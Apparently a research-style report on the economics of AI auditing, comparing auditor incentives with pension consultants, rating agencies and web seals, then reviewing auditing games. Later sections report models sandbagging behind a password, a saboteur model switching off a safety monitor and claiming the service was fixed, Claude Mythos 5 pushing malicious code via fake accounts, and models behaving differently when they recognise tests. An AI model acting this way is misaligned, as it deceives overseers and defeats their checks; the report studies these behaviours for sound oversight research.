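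The consultants could produce this gap without inventing numbers because they chose what to count and what to compare it with, and no rule required a standard form of reporting. The table lists the four main practices. The last column gives the average effect of each practice if all three firms had used only that one, so the figures don't add up to the total gap.

| Practice | Why it flatters the record | Percentage points added per year |
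|---|---|---|
| Comparing picks with a market index instead of similar products | The average product also beat its index before fees, so random picks would have done so too | 0.65 |
| Counting only products that kept a top rating for a set period, typically five years | A product that did badly and lost its rating after four years and nine months drops out | 0.48 |
| Including backfilled and simulated returns | Managers are more likely to add a product's past results to a database if they were good, and can simulate a history for a new one | 0.34 |
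| Leaving out some products and categories | Products that had since closed were the most likely to be missing | No reliable average effect, but 0.41 for one firm |

Backfilling mattered much more than simulation, since 42% of the returns in the database were backfilled and only 0.4% were simulated. As for the omissions, two firms' calculations included 81% of the recommended products that were still open to investors but only 51% of those that no longer existed. Together, the four practices explain 54% to 71% of the exaggeration, depending on the firm. Smaller differences in data and weighting probably account for much of the rest.

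The success rates that firms claimed were just as misleading. One firm said that 88% of its picks beat their benchmarks over five years, and another said 76%. When Cookson and colleagues compared the picks with the median product of the same type, about 52% did better, little more than expected by chance. Products that consultants advised clients to sell beat their benchmarks by 0.50% a year, compared with 0.45% for those they recommended. The equivalent in AI auditing would be for systems that failed an audit to prove as safe as those that passed.

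The recommended products did stay slightly closer to their benchmarks than other products. A trustee who fears an embarrassing result more than a mediocre one may value this, but consultants were advertising higher returns.

Clients couldn't correct for the exaggeration by subtracting the same amount from every consultant's claims, because the firms used different methods. Cookson and colleagues found that ranking the firms by claimed performance gave a different order from ranking them by actual performance, so a client who chose the most impressive record would not reliably have got the better adviser.

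AI auditors could produce equally impressive figures without lying. An auditor might advertise that it found more flaws than the developer's own tests did, even though any competent outsider would have. It could leave out clients that stopped using it after an accident, or publish its private warnings only after they had come true. To notice, relying parties would have to see the full list of the auditor's past judgments, which belongs to the auditor.

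Outsiders had difficulty finding out how well consultants performed. The University of Oxford's *Shining a bright light into a dark corner* reports that Jenkinson and Jones began in 2012 with one consultancy that willingly shared its data. They found that its recommendations didn't add the value it claimed, and the consultancy then blocked publication. It would presumably have welcomed publication of a good result. Evidence that sellers release voluntarily is therefore likely to make them look better than they are, even when independent researchers do the analysis.

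The later studies got around this by using a survey company's records and data obtained through the regulator's powers. But the survey combined all the consultants' answers, and the regulator's data came on condition that nobody name the firms. Pension funds could learn that consultants in general added no measurable value, but they still couldn't tell which consultant was better than the rest.

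## What happens when the inspected company chooses the inspector

A developer buying an audit may not want a good one, unlike newsletter subscribers and pension trustees, who want good advice even when they can't recognise it. If customers and regulators will see the report, a clean one may be worth more to the developer than an accurate one. The weak auditor can then win the work even when everyone knows how good each auditor is, as can also happen when buyers want only a certificate.

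Suppose that in the earlier worked example, a reported flaw would cost the developer $30m in lost sales. The developer then expects to lose $2.4m by hiring the strong auditor (an 8% chance of losing $30m) and $0.3m by hiring the weak one (a 1% chance), so it would pay up to $2.1m more for the weak audit. A hospital chain choosing the auditor itself would pay up to $1.4m more for the strong one.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and warned that there is clear precedent for companies compromising auditors they select, pay or employ. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a scheme in which factories no longer chose or paid them.

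### How little a certifier needs to reveal

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that learns what a seller knows and then decides how much to tell buyers. In a range of settings, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

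Suppose AI systems are worth between $0 and $10m to a customer, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows what its own system is worth. Customers expect every developer to get a certificate, so they assume that an uncertified system is worthless. A certificate that reveals nothing about quality then raises what customers will pay from nothing to $5m, the average value, and the certifier can charge almost $5m for it. Every developer buys one, because a small profit is better than none. A developer with a $9m system would like to prove its value, but the certifier doesn't offer a certificate that would show it. If some systems would do customers more harm than good, the certifier gains by refusing to certify them, which is how the minimum standard arises.

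A certifier like this needs little skill. If all serious developers can pass, an auditor who can find subtler flaws earns nothing extra for it.

The result depends on quality being fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that certifiers have to reveal information when sellers choose how much to invest in quality. This gives some hope for AI, since developers choose how much to spend on safety, and a certificate that anyone can get gives them no reason to spend more.

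Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, a rival could offer the developer with the $9m system the proof it wants. Once the best systems had that proof, customers would think less of systems with vague certificates, and the next-best developers would want proof too. This works only if customers notice which certificate a developer chose and ask why.

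### Shopping for the best report

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, have long faced the same temptation as AI auditors. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the early 1970s, at about the time cheap photocopying spread, the agencies began charging bond issuers instead (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Investors could copy a rating without paying for it, which is the difficulty Arrow described.

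Issuers of complex securities could then ask several agencies for a proposed rating and pay only for the ones they wanted published. In 2008, the president of Moody's acknowledged that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

Ratings shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, assume that agencies report truthfully but make errors. Ratings differ more when an asset is more complicated, so its issuer gains more by publishing only the highest.

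The same thing can happen with audits. Suppose all auditors in the worked example are strong, and a developer who gets a bad report can hide it and hire another auditor, up to three in total. If the auditors miss flaws independently, a developer with a flawed system has a 49% chance of getting a clean report, compared with 20% from a single audit. About 5% of the clean reports that customers see will then cover flawed systems, up from about 2%. Shopping helps the developer less if the auditors tend to miss the same flaws, and more if some of them are weak.

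*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds agencies that are willing to lie. In its model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer decides whether to pay to have it published. An agency that rates a bad investment as good earns a fee now but loses reputation if the investment defaults. Sophisticated investors account for the agency's incentive to inflate ratings, but "trusting" investors, who might be fund managers whose pay barely depends on the outcome, take the rating at face value.

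Credit rating agencies inflate ratings when many investors are trusting and the risk to the agencies' reputation is low, as in a boom. They also inflate ratings more for clients who bring them a lot of business. Bolton and colleagues cite an official finding that 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals in a sample of securities backed by subprime mortgages. The market for frontier AI audits could be even more concentrated, since only six developers signed the White House accord.

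In this model, two agencies can be worse than one. Two ratings could tell investors more, but an issuer with one good rating and one bad can publish only the good one. Lizzeri is more optimistic about competition, partly because the certifiers in his model commit in advance to what they will disclose. The agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model make no such commitment, and some investors don't ask why a rating is missing.

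In this model, paying the agency before it reports removes its reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for a better rating unless every rating becomes public. AI auditors who charge in advance are in a similar position, though they may still hope for repeat business.

A developer may even start with a strict auditor. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2010), whose work Bolton and colleagues summarise, found that sellers may try the strictest certifier first and go to an easier one if they fail, provided nobody will learn of the failure. A strict auditor can therefore have plenty of clients while its unfavourable reports stay out of the public record.

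### What happened when a third rating agency grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch, a smaller agency, grew through mergers and by winning business. Its share of ratings in the typical industry rose from under 10% in 1997 to about a third in 2007, with faster growth in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used these differences between industries to study how the two older agencies' ratings changed as competition increased between 1995 and 2006.

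One study found that credit ratings rose as Fitch gained market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share of an industry was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. Comparing each company only with itself over time lowered the estimate to about one in nine, and the result was only weakly significant. Ratings also became a poorer guide to the interest rates that investors demanded.

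The largest change was in how well ratings predicted default. Companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large one.

Becker and Milbourn suggest this happened because competition reduced the future profits an agency could protect by being accurate, which gave it more reason to please its existing clients. They don't think shopping is the explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay, so an issuer can't suppress a bad rating.

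Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. This weakens the case that competition made agencies more generous, though it doesn't directly address the result on predicting defaults.

Results from other markets also differ. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market, and that share analysts' work improved with competition. Investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, and the forecasts soon prove right or wrong. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* presents evidence that the agency DBRS rated government bonds fairly leniently to gain business, but that pressure from regulators weakened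 the incentive to do so.

Competition among AI auditors is more likely to resemble competition among bond raters than among share analysts, because developers usually choose the auditor and mistakes may take years to appear. Developers should also find it easier to shop for a favorable audit than corporate bond issuers do to shop for a favorable rating. An agency can rate an ordinary company from its public accounts without permission, but the issuer of a complicated mortgage security can prevent an unwanted rating by withholding information. AI developers can block unwanted audits of unreleased models in the same way.

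### Web seals that attracted the wrong sites

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organisations that certified their privacy practices. The best known was TRUSTe, which charged the sites it certified. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with a seal were more trustworthy than sites without one.

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. In Edelman's notation, where *s* is the seal, *t* is a trustworthy site and *t̄* is an untrustworthy one, the condition is

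P(*s* | *t*) > P(*s* | *t̄*)

For example, if 10% of good sites and 20% of bad ones have the seal, a visitor who sees it should trust the site less.

Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, in a sample of over 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, more than twice the rate for sites without it. Most certified sites were still fine, but the seal was weak evidence that a site was untrustworthy. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. The data on trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems gave websites single-use email addresses to see how much spam followed, and installed downloads on test computers to look for spyware. Edelman sat on the company's advisory board.

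TRUSTe seldom punished the sites it certified. It revoked two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to require a site to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, in violation of its privacy policy.

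TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe checked privacy practices against its own rules, while SiteAdvisor looked for behaviour that annoys or harms users. One certified site, Maxmoolah, had a privacy policy that let it share email addresses, and an address given to it in a test received 485 emails a week.

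Hundreds of sites renewed their seals every year, although customers who learned all this should have ignored the seals and sites should then have stopped paying for them. Sites could measure the benefit of a seal by displaying it to only some visitors. Edelman suggests that some people learn slowly or never check. TRUSTe also began with reputable members, who wanted private certification as an alternative to regulation, and less reputable sites could later profit from the trust those members had earned.

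Edelman's evidence is about bad sites seeking seals, and it doesn't show that bad certifiers drove out good ones. BBBOnline, a stricter rival, operated at the same time, and its seal was a modest sign that a site was trustworthy. In AI, careless developers may likewise be the most eager to seek an easy certificate. Lenient certifiers would then have plenty of work even if strict ones survived.

### What AI developers do with outside findings

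If developers faced visible consequences for ignoring bad findings, it would matter less which inspector they hired. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Casper, Singh and colleagues, looked for public evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. They collected 449 reports government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

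The researchers classed a minority of these, 211, as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a definite measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one with binding force.

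The 86% may overstate the share of serious warnings that developers ignored. A company may fix a flaw and say nothing, because crediting the finder would publicize the flaw, or it may replace the model soon afterwards. The study also covers published reports, so it would miss problems that testers reported privately and developers fixed before release. The other 25 findings do have documented measures, but some of those measures may not have worked.

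Many of the findings also came from people the developers hadn't chosen, so the study can't compare chosen auditors with unwelcome ones. It does show that outsiders usually can't tell from public evidence whether a warning led to any change. An auditor who prevents a disaster may therefore have no evidence of it to show future clients. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies document their corrections and that the verifier test the system again, which would produce much of the missing evidence.

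### New York City's audits of hiring tools

A 2021 New York City law requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias by race and sex every year, and to post a summary of the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

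In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers soon after enforcement began in July 2023. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. A missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, that it considers its tool exempt, or that it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

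Almost all the posted audits also reported impact ratios above 0.8. The impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor result had reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that the law didn't apply to it, and in either case the public would see no report. Employers could therefore choose which results to make public without looking for a lenient auditor.

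### Choosing what the auditor sees and publishes

A developer can hire a strong auditor and still control the outcome through the contract. When the consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, HireVue handled publication. Conflicting accounts of the audit followed, which Raji and colleagues use as a warning about hired consultants. A company can also use a respected organization's name to support a narrow claim. Clearview AI advertised that its facial recognition was perfectly accurate under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The accuracy claim had no bearing on the legal disputes over how Clearview had obtained its photographs.

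Contracts for auditing frontier models can include an exit clause, which lets the developer stop publication of the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that such clauses would encourage developers to take part, but would also let them keep adverse findings from the public. Customers would then be unable to tell whether a developer had blocked publication or had never hired an auditor.

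Relying parties could discourage this by assuming the worst about a developer that publishes nothing. Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood, explains the difficulty in notes on third-party risk assessment. If assessors score a secretive developer by their best guess, a developer that is doing worse than people think benefits from staying secretive. If they mark it down for secrecy, the score no longer measures risk and the developer can easily discredit it. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies, had this problem when it gave Google a poor mark for security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind found its scores less credible as a result.

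To get developers to cooperate, auditors may also make their reports less useful. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. But Shlegeris describes the report as deliberately very hard to use for comparing developers. The report also acknowledges removing some supporting context without marking each omission. These compromises may have been worthwhile, since the alternative was probably no report, but they leave customers unable to choose the safest of the four developers.

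An auditor inside a company also depends on what the staff are willing to tell it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

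These accounts don't show whether the researchers mishandled secrets or the company punished them for speaking openly. Companies have legitimate secrets, including some that attackers could use. But whichever account is right, employees who are unsure what they may tell an auditor will probably tell the auditor less. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

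### Why a developer might want a demanding auditor

Developers also suffer when their systems cause harm, and a strong auditor can help prevent it. In the worked example, if a reported flaw costs the developer $30m in sales and auditors charge only their costs, the developer should prefer the strong auditor once it expects to lose more than about $43m from an undetected flaw. The relying party loses $20m, so making the developer cover that loss in full wouldn't be enough to make it prefer the strong auditor.

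The answer changes if the auditor reports only to the developer. Suppose the developer can fix a reported flaw for $1m without losing any sales. It should then prefer the strong auditor if an undetected flaw would cost it more than about $14m. A developer that must pay the full $20m would therefore hire a strong auditor for its own use and a weak one for the report it shows customers. Evidence that developers value demanding evaluators doesn't show that they want demanding public audits.

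OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company invites outside testers to guard against blind spots, validate its safety claims and build trust. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists repeated partnerships with OpenAI, from o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and one with Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits Anthropic for committing to third-party audits in its safety framework, but criticises the industry's frameworks because some lack genuinely independent audits.

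A developer that wanted only a certificate could have found a less demanding evaluator than METR, and letting METR publish without approval was a real concession. Repeated partnerships are weaker evidence, because a developer may return to an auditor for its skill, its famous name or its tact. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the field's independence.

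Reputation has also sometimes protected quality when the inspected company pays. Becker and Milbourn cite Covitz and Harrison (2003), who found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. But these agencies, like the financial auditors that Doxey and colleagues studied, had long histories, and investors could eventually count their mistakes.

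Customers may not penalise soft audits on their own. Edelman cites research on shopping websites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing buyers, which suggests that buyers rewarded the seal without checking who had issued it. A large bank or hospital chain could ask harder questions. Insurers have a stronger motive to scrutinise audits because they pay the claims if a clean report turns out to be wrong. An insurer that covered many AI systems might also learn which auditors' clients cost it the most.

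Courts and prosecutors can punish auditors severely, but often only after the damage is done. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until Enron's frauds came to light in 2001. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm collapsed before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Andersen failed to stand up to Enron even though it had a decades-old reputation and thousands of other clients to protect, and a new AI audit firm with one large client has much less to lose.

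## How well AI auditors find real problems, and how much they differ

Which AI auditors stay in the market matters mainly if they differ in the flaws they find. Their ability to find flaws is hard to measure because nobody knows how many an ordinary AI system has. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and another team tries to find the flaw without being told what it is.

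### Games with human auditors

In a 2025 game run by Anthropic, four human teams tried to discover an objective that a model had learned to conceal. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which the model tried to score well with whatever was grading it instead of doing what its users wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If each team had the same chance of success, the usual 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 19% to 99%.

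*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with FAR.AI and Anthropic. Three or four people trained five models. Two of the models were sandbagging, doing badly on some tests unless the question contained a password. The other three were harmless. To confuse the auditors, the trainers could also give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

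A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours, about a month's work for one person, to decide which of five models were sandbagging. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example was enough to make a sandbagging model show its full ability, and the auditors used the jump in score to identify the sandbagging model they had missed. But some harmless models also improved with training, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly, as many as they would have got right by accusing every model of sandbagging.

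The trainers in this game tried to defeat the auditors, as a dishonest developer might, so flaws that arise by accident may be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues also point out that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. One of them, given a crashing safety monitor to repair, switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and reported that the service was fixed. Bowman, who helps to audit Anthropic's real models, examined these three and two harmless models without knowing which were which. He correctly identified all five within the two hours allowed,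 with the help of about 2,100 test conversations that an automated auditor had already run and scored.

How well skilled people do in these tests therefore depends largely on how well the flaw is hidden. They can get everything right in two hours or almost everything wrong in 160 hours. Buyers learn very little from an auditor's advertised 100% success rate in such tests unless they also know how difficult the tests were.

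### Automated auditors

An AI agent can play the same auditing game repeatedly because it starts afresh each time, whereas people can't once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used such an agent to examine 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing sources on AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, with one model for each combination.

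The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A second AI that wrote many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
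| A second AI that set up many conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI that wrote many opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The same agent found the hidden behaviour more than twice as often with the best tool as with the worst. It did worse with the honesty tool than with no tool, because the altered models often falsely confessed to misconduct and the agent wasted effort following up those confessions.

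These success rates are generous in that the benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms, since all 56 models have something to find. A real auditor who made ten accusations about every client would raise many false alarms.

How a model had learned its behaviour affected the agent's success about as much as the tools did. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest models to audit, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. The average fell to 22.2% for the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On these, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of model better resembles a future model with a dangerous flaw, so auditors who test their tools on only one kind may have too much confidence in them.

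Deeper access to a model does not always make an audit better. Tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

The agent also failed to make good use of its tools and evidence. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have asked a model to continue raw text, it never did. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the planted behaviour, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

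### People and machines compared

Automated auditors have also attempted the game that Anthropic gave to its four human teams. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by Anthropic researchers, reports that a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and that combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

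People also helped with this kind of reading in the sabotage game. The automated auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence was lost when scores were averaged over thousands of conversations. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. He still missed some evidence, such as one saboteur continuing the prompt "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert security holes into Anthropic's systems.

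Experts also miss mistakes that AI models find. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compared how well experts and AI models find mistakes in tests for AI agents. In one test, the official solution dropped two biological samples without any instruction to do so. All five AI models caught this mistake, which the experts had missed.

Today's models are considerably better than the ones in these experiments, so automated auditors have probably improved, though the models they examine are also more capable. If cheap automated auditors became as good as the best human auditors, auditors would differ less in ability and adverse selection would matter less. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models and their agent, so any auditor can use them.

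But auditors who share a tool share its blind spots. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues on activation oracles, which are language models trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. The researchers built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it was built from but caught the other one. An auditor who builds tools from the developer's own model could therefore miss that model's flaw. Hiring a second auditor wouldn't help much if both used the same tools.

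### Why auditors disagree about the same model

Two equally good auditors can reach different conclusions about the same model. In one set of AuditBench trials, the agent used a tool that identifies the concepts active inside a model to look for a hidden bias against AI regulation. It succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. At a 50% success rate, two identical auditors would disagree about half the time by luck alone.

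Auditors can also be good at finding different flaws. With Petri's results, the agent identified models that deferred to users even when the users were wrong in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 of 64 using chat alone. But it identified models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 of 64 using chat alone. An auditor's detection rate averages results over many kinds of flaw, so which of two auditors is better can depend on which flaws the client's system has.

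Auditors may agree about what a model did but disagree about what it means. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at UK AISI, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI and Anthropic each analysed the model's behaviour.

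XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that two organisations each found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been better at recognising that they were being tested. The test results alone don't show which explanation is right, and a customer needs to know that to decide whether to trust the newer models.

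### How much of the difference is skill

Access affects what auditors find. In the sandbagging game, auditors caught a model they had previously missed after they were allowed to train it. Seeing the model's reasoning can also matter, because an auditor who saw only the finished work could easily be fooled. In tests by UK AISI, models sometimes reasoned about sabotage but presented their work as harmless. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, did this in 65% of the cases where it continued sabotage it had already reasoned about, compared with 5% to 8% for two older models.

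Auditors may get little from documents without someone to explain them. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that giving them a million documents achieves no more than giving them nothing. Since the developer decides whom auditors may talk to, a mediocre auditor whose contract gives good access to people may find more than an excellent one whose contract does not.

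A client with enough time and money can also improve its chances of finding a problem by running more agents, without needing a better auditor. If one agent has a 13% chance of finding a hidden objective, there is a 75% chance that at least one of ten independent agents will find it. This only helps if someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and it would help much less if the agents all made the same mistake.

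To measure skill alone, researchers would have to give several auditors the same model, access and budget. Anthropic's four-team game comes closest among the human games, but the one team's failure could have been due to skill, access or luck. The Anthropic researchers who built the automated agents say that human auditors vary in skill and that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful test.

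AuditBench offers an indirect measure. When the agent chose on its own how to use the three best methods in the table, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone. When a second AI wrote a varied set of prompts for it, it succeeded 52% to 58% of the time. Access was the same in both cases, so most of the improvement came from using it better, although the second AI also made more attempts.

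The earlier worked example assumed that strong auditors find 80% of flaws and weak ones 10%. If they found 58% and 35% instead, a strong audit would be worth $1.16m to the relying party and a weak one $0.70m. If a strong audit still cost $1.0m and a weak one $0.1m, the relying party would get better value from the weak one, and losing the strong auditors would do little harm. If a strong audit cost only $0.5m, strong auditors would stay in the market even if buyers assumed that every auditor was weak. So adverse selection is a serious problem only where auditors' detection rates differ by much more than this.

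For some flaws, auditors can differ even more than in the worked example. On the easiest kind of model, the agent found the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. But it could reliably find flattery through chat alone, and no tool helped much with the hardest kind of model, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Ability seems to matter most for moderately difficult flaws, since nearly every auditor finds the easy ones and hardly any finds the hardest. Adverse selection would therefore do the most damage for those flaws, and paying strong auditors more wouldn't by itself reveal flaws that no existing method can find.

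### When the model recognises the test

An audit method may miss problems if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. In one set of tests by UK AISI, every model could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use when prompted to do so. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

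There is evidence that recognising a test often has some effect on what a model does, though not always. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test conversations, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

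Auditors could miss many more flaws when models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose an auditor's methods catch a flaw 80% of the time when the model doesn't recognise the test and 10% of the time when it does. If models recognise half of all tests, the true detection rate is 45%. An auditor that measured its methods on older models that didn't recognise tests would still believe the rate was 80%.

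The answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. In the Transluce study *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. Half were well-known people, including 70 in AI. When the user appeared to be one of those 70, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would behave as it had said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems.

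Those averages are small, but the effect was much larger for some people. Claude gave substantive help with possibly harmful requests 8 percentage points more often than usual when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads its character training at Anthropic, and 13 points less often when the user appeared to be Emily Bender. Two auditors running the same test of whether a model helps with such requests could get results about 21 points apart because of the names on their accounts.

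Auditors used to have some chance of noticing this in the model's written reasoning. In a comparison of 24 models, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning. The latest Claude and GPT models do so less than 3% of the time, although their behaviour still changes. Gemini 3.5 Flash is an exception at 63%.

Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. For example, a flaw that appears only when someone asks for help with a biological weapon might not turn up in a million ordinary conversations. Auditors probably need both sampling and targeted tests, but they depend on the developer for access to real conversations.

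Test awareness can also lead an auditor to excuse a real flaw. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

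Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. An auditor who wants to keep a client happy could easily dismiss the behaviour as role-play.

### What auditors know about their own detection rates

An auditor can estimate part of its own error. UK AISI built an automated monitor to catch models cheating in tests, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how often it missed the kind of cheating people can spot. The institute treats its totals as a minimum because both the monitor and the people may have missed some cheating.

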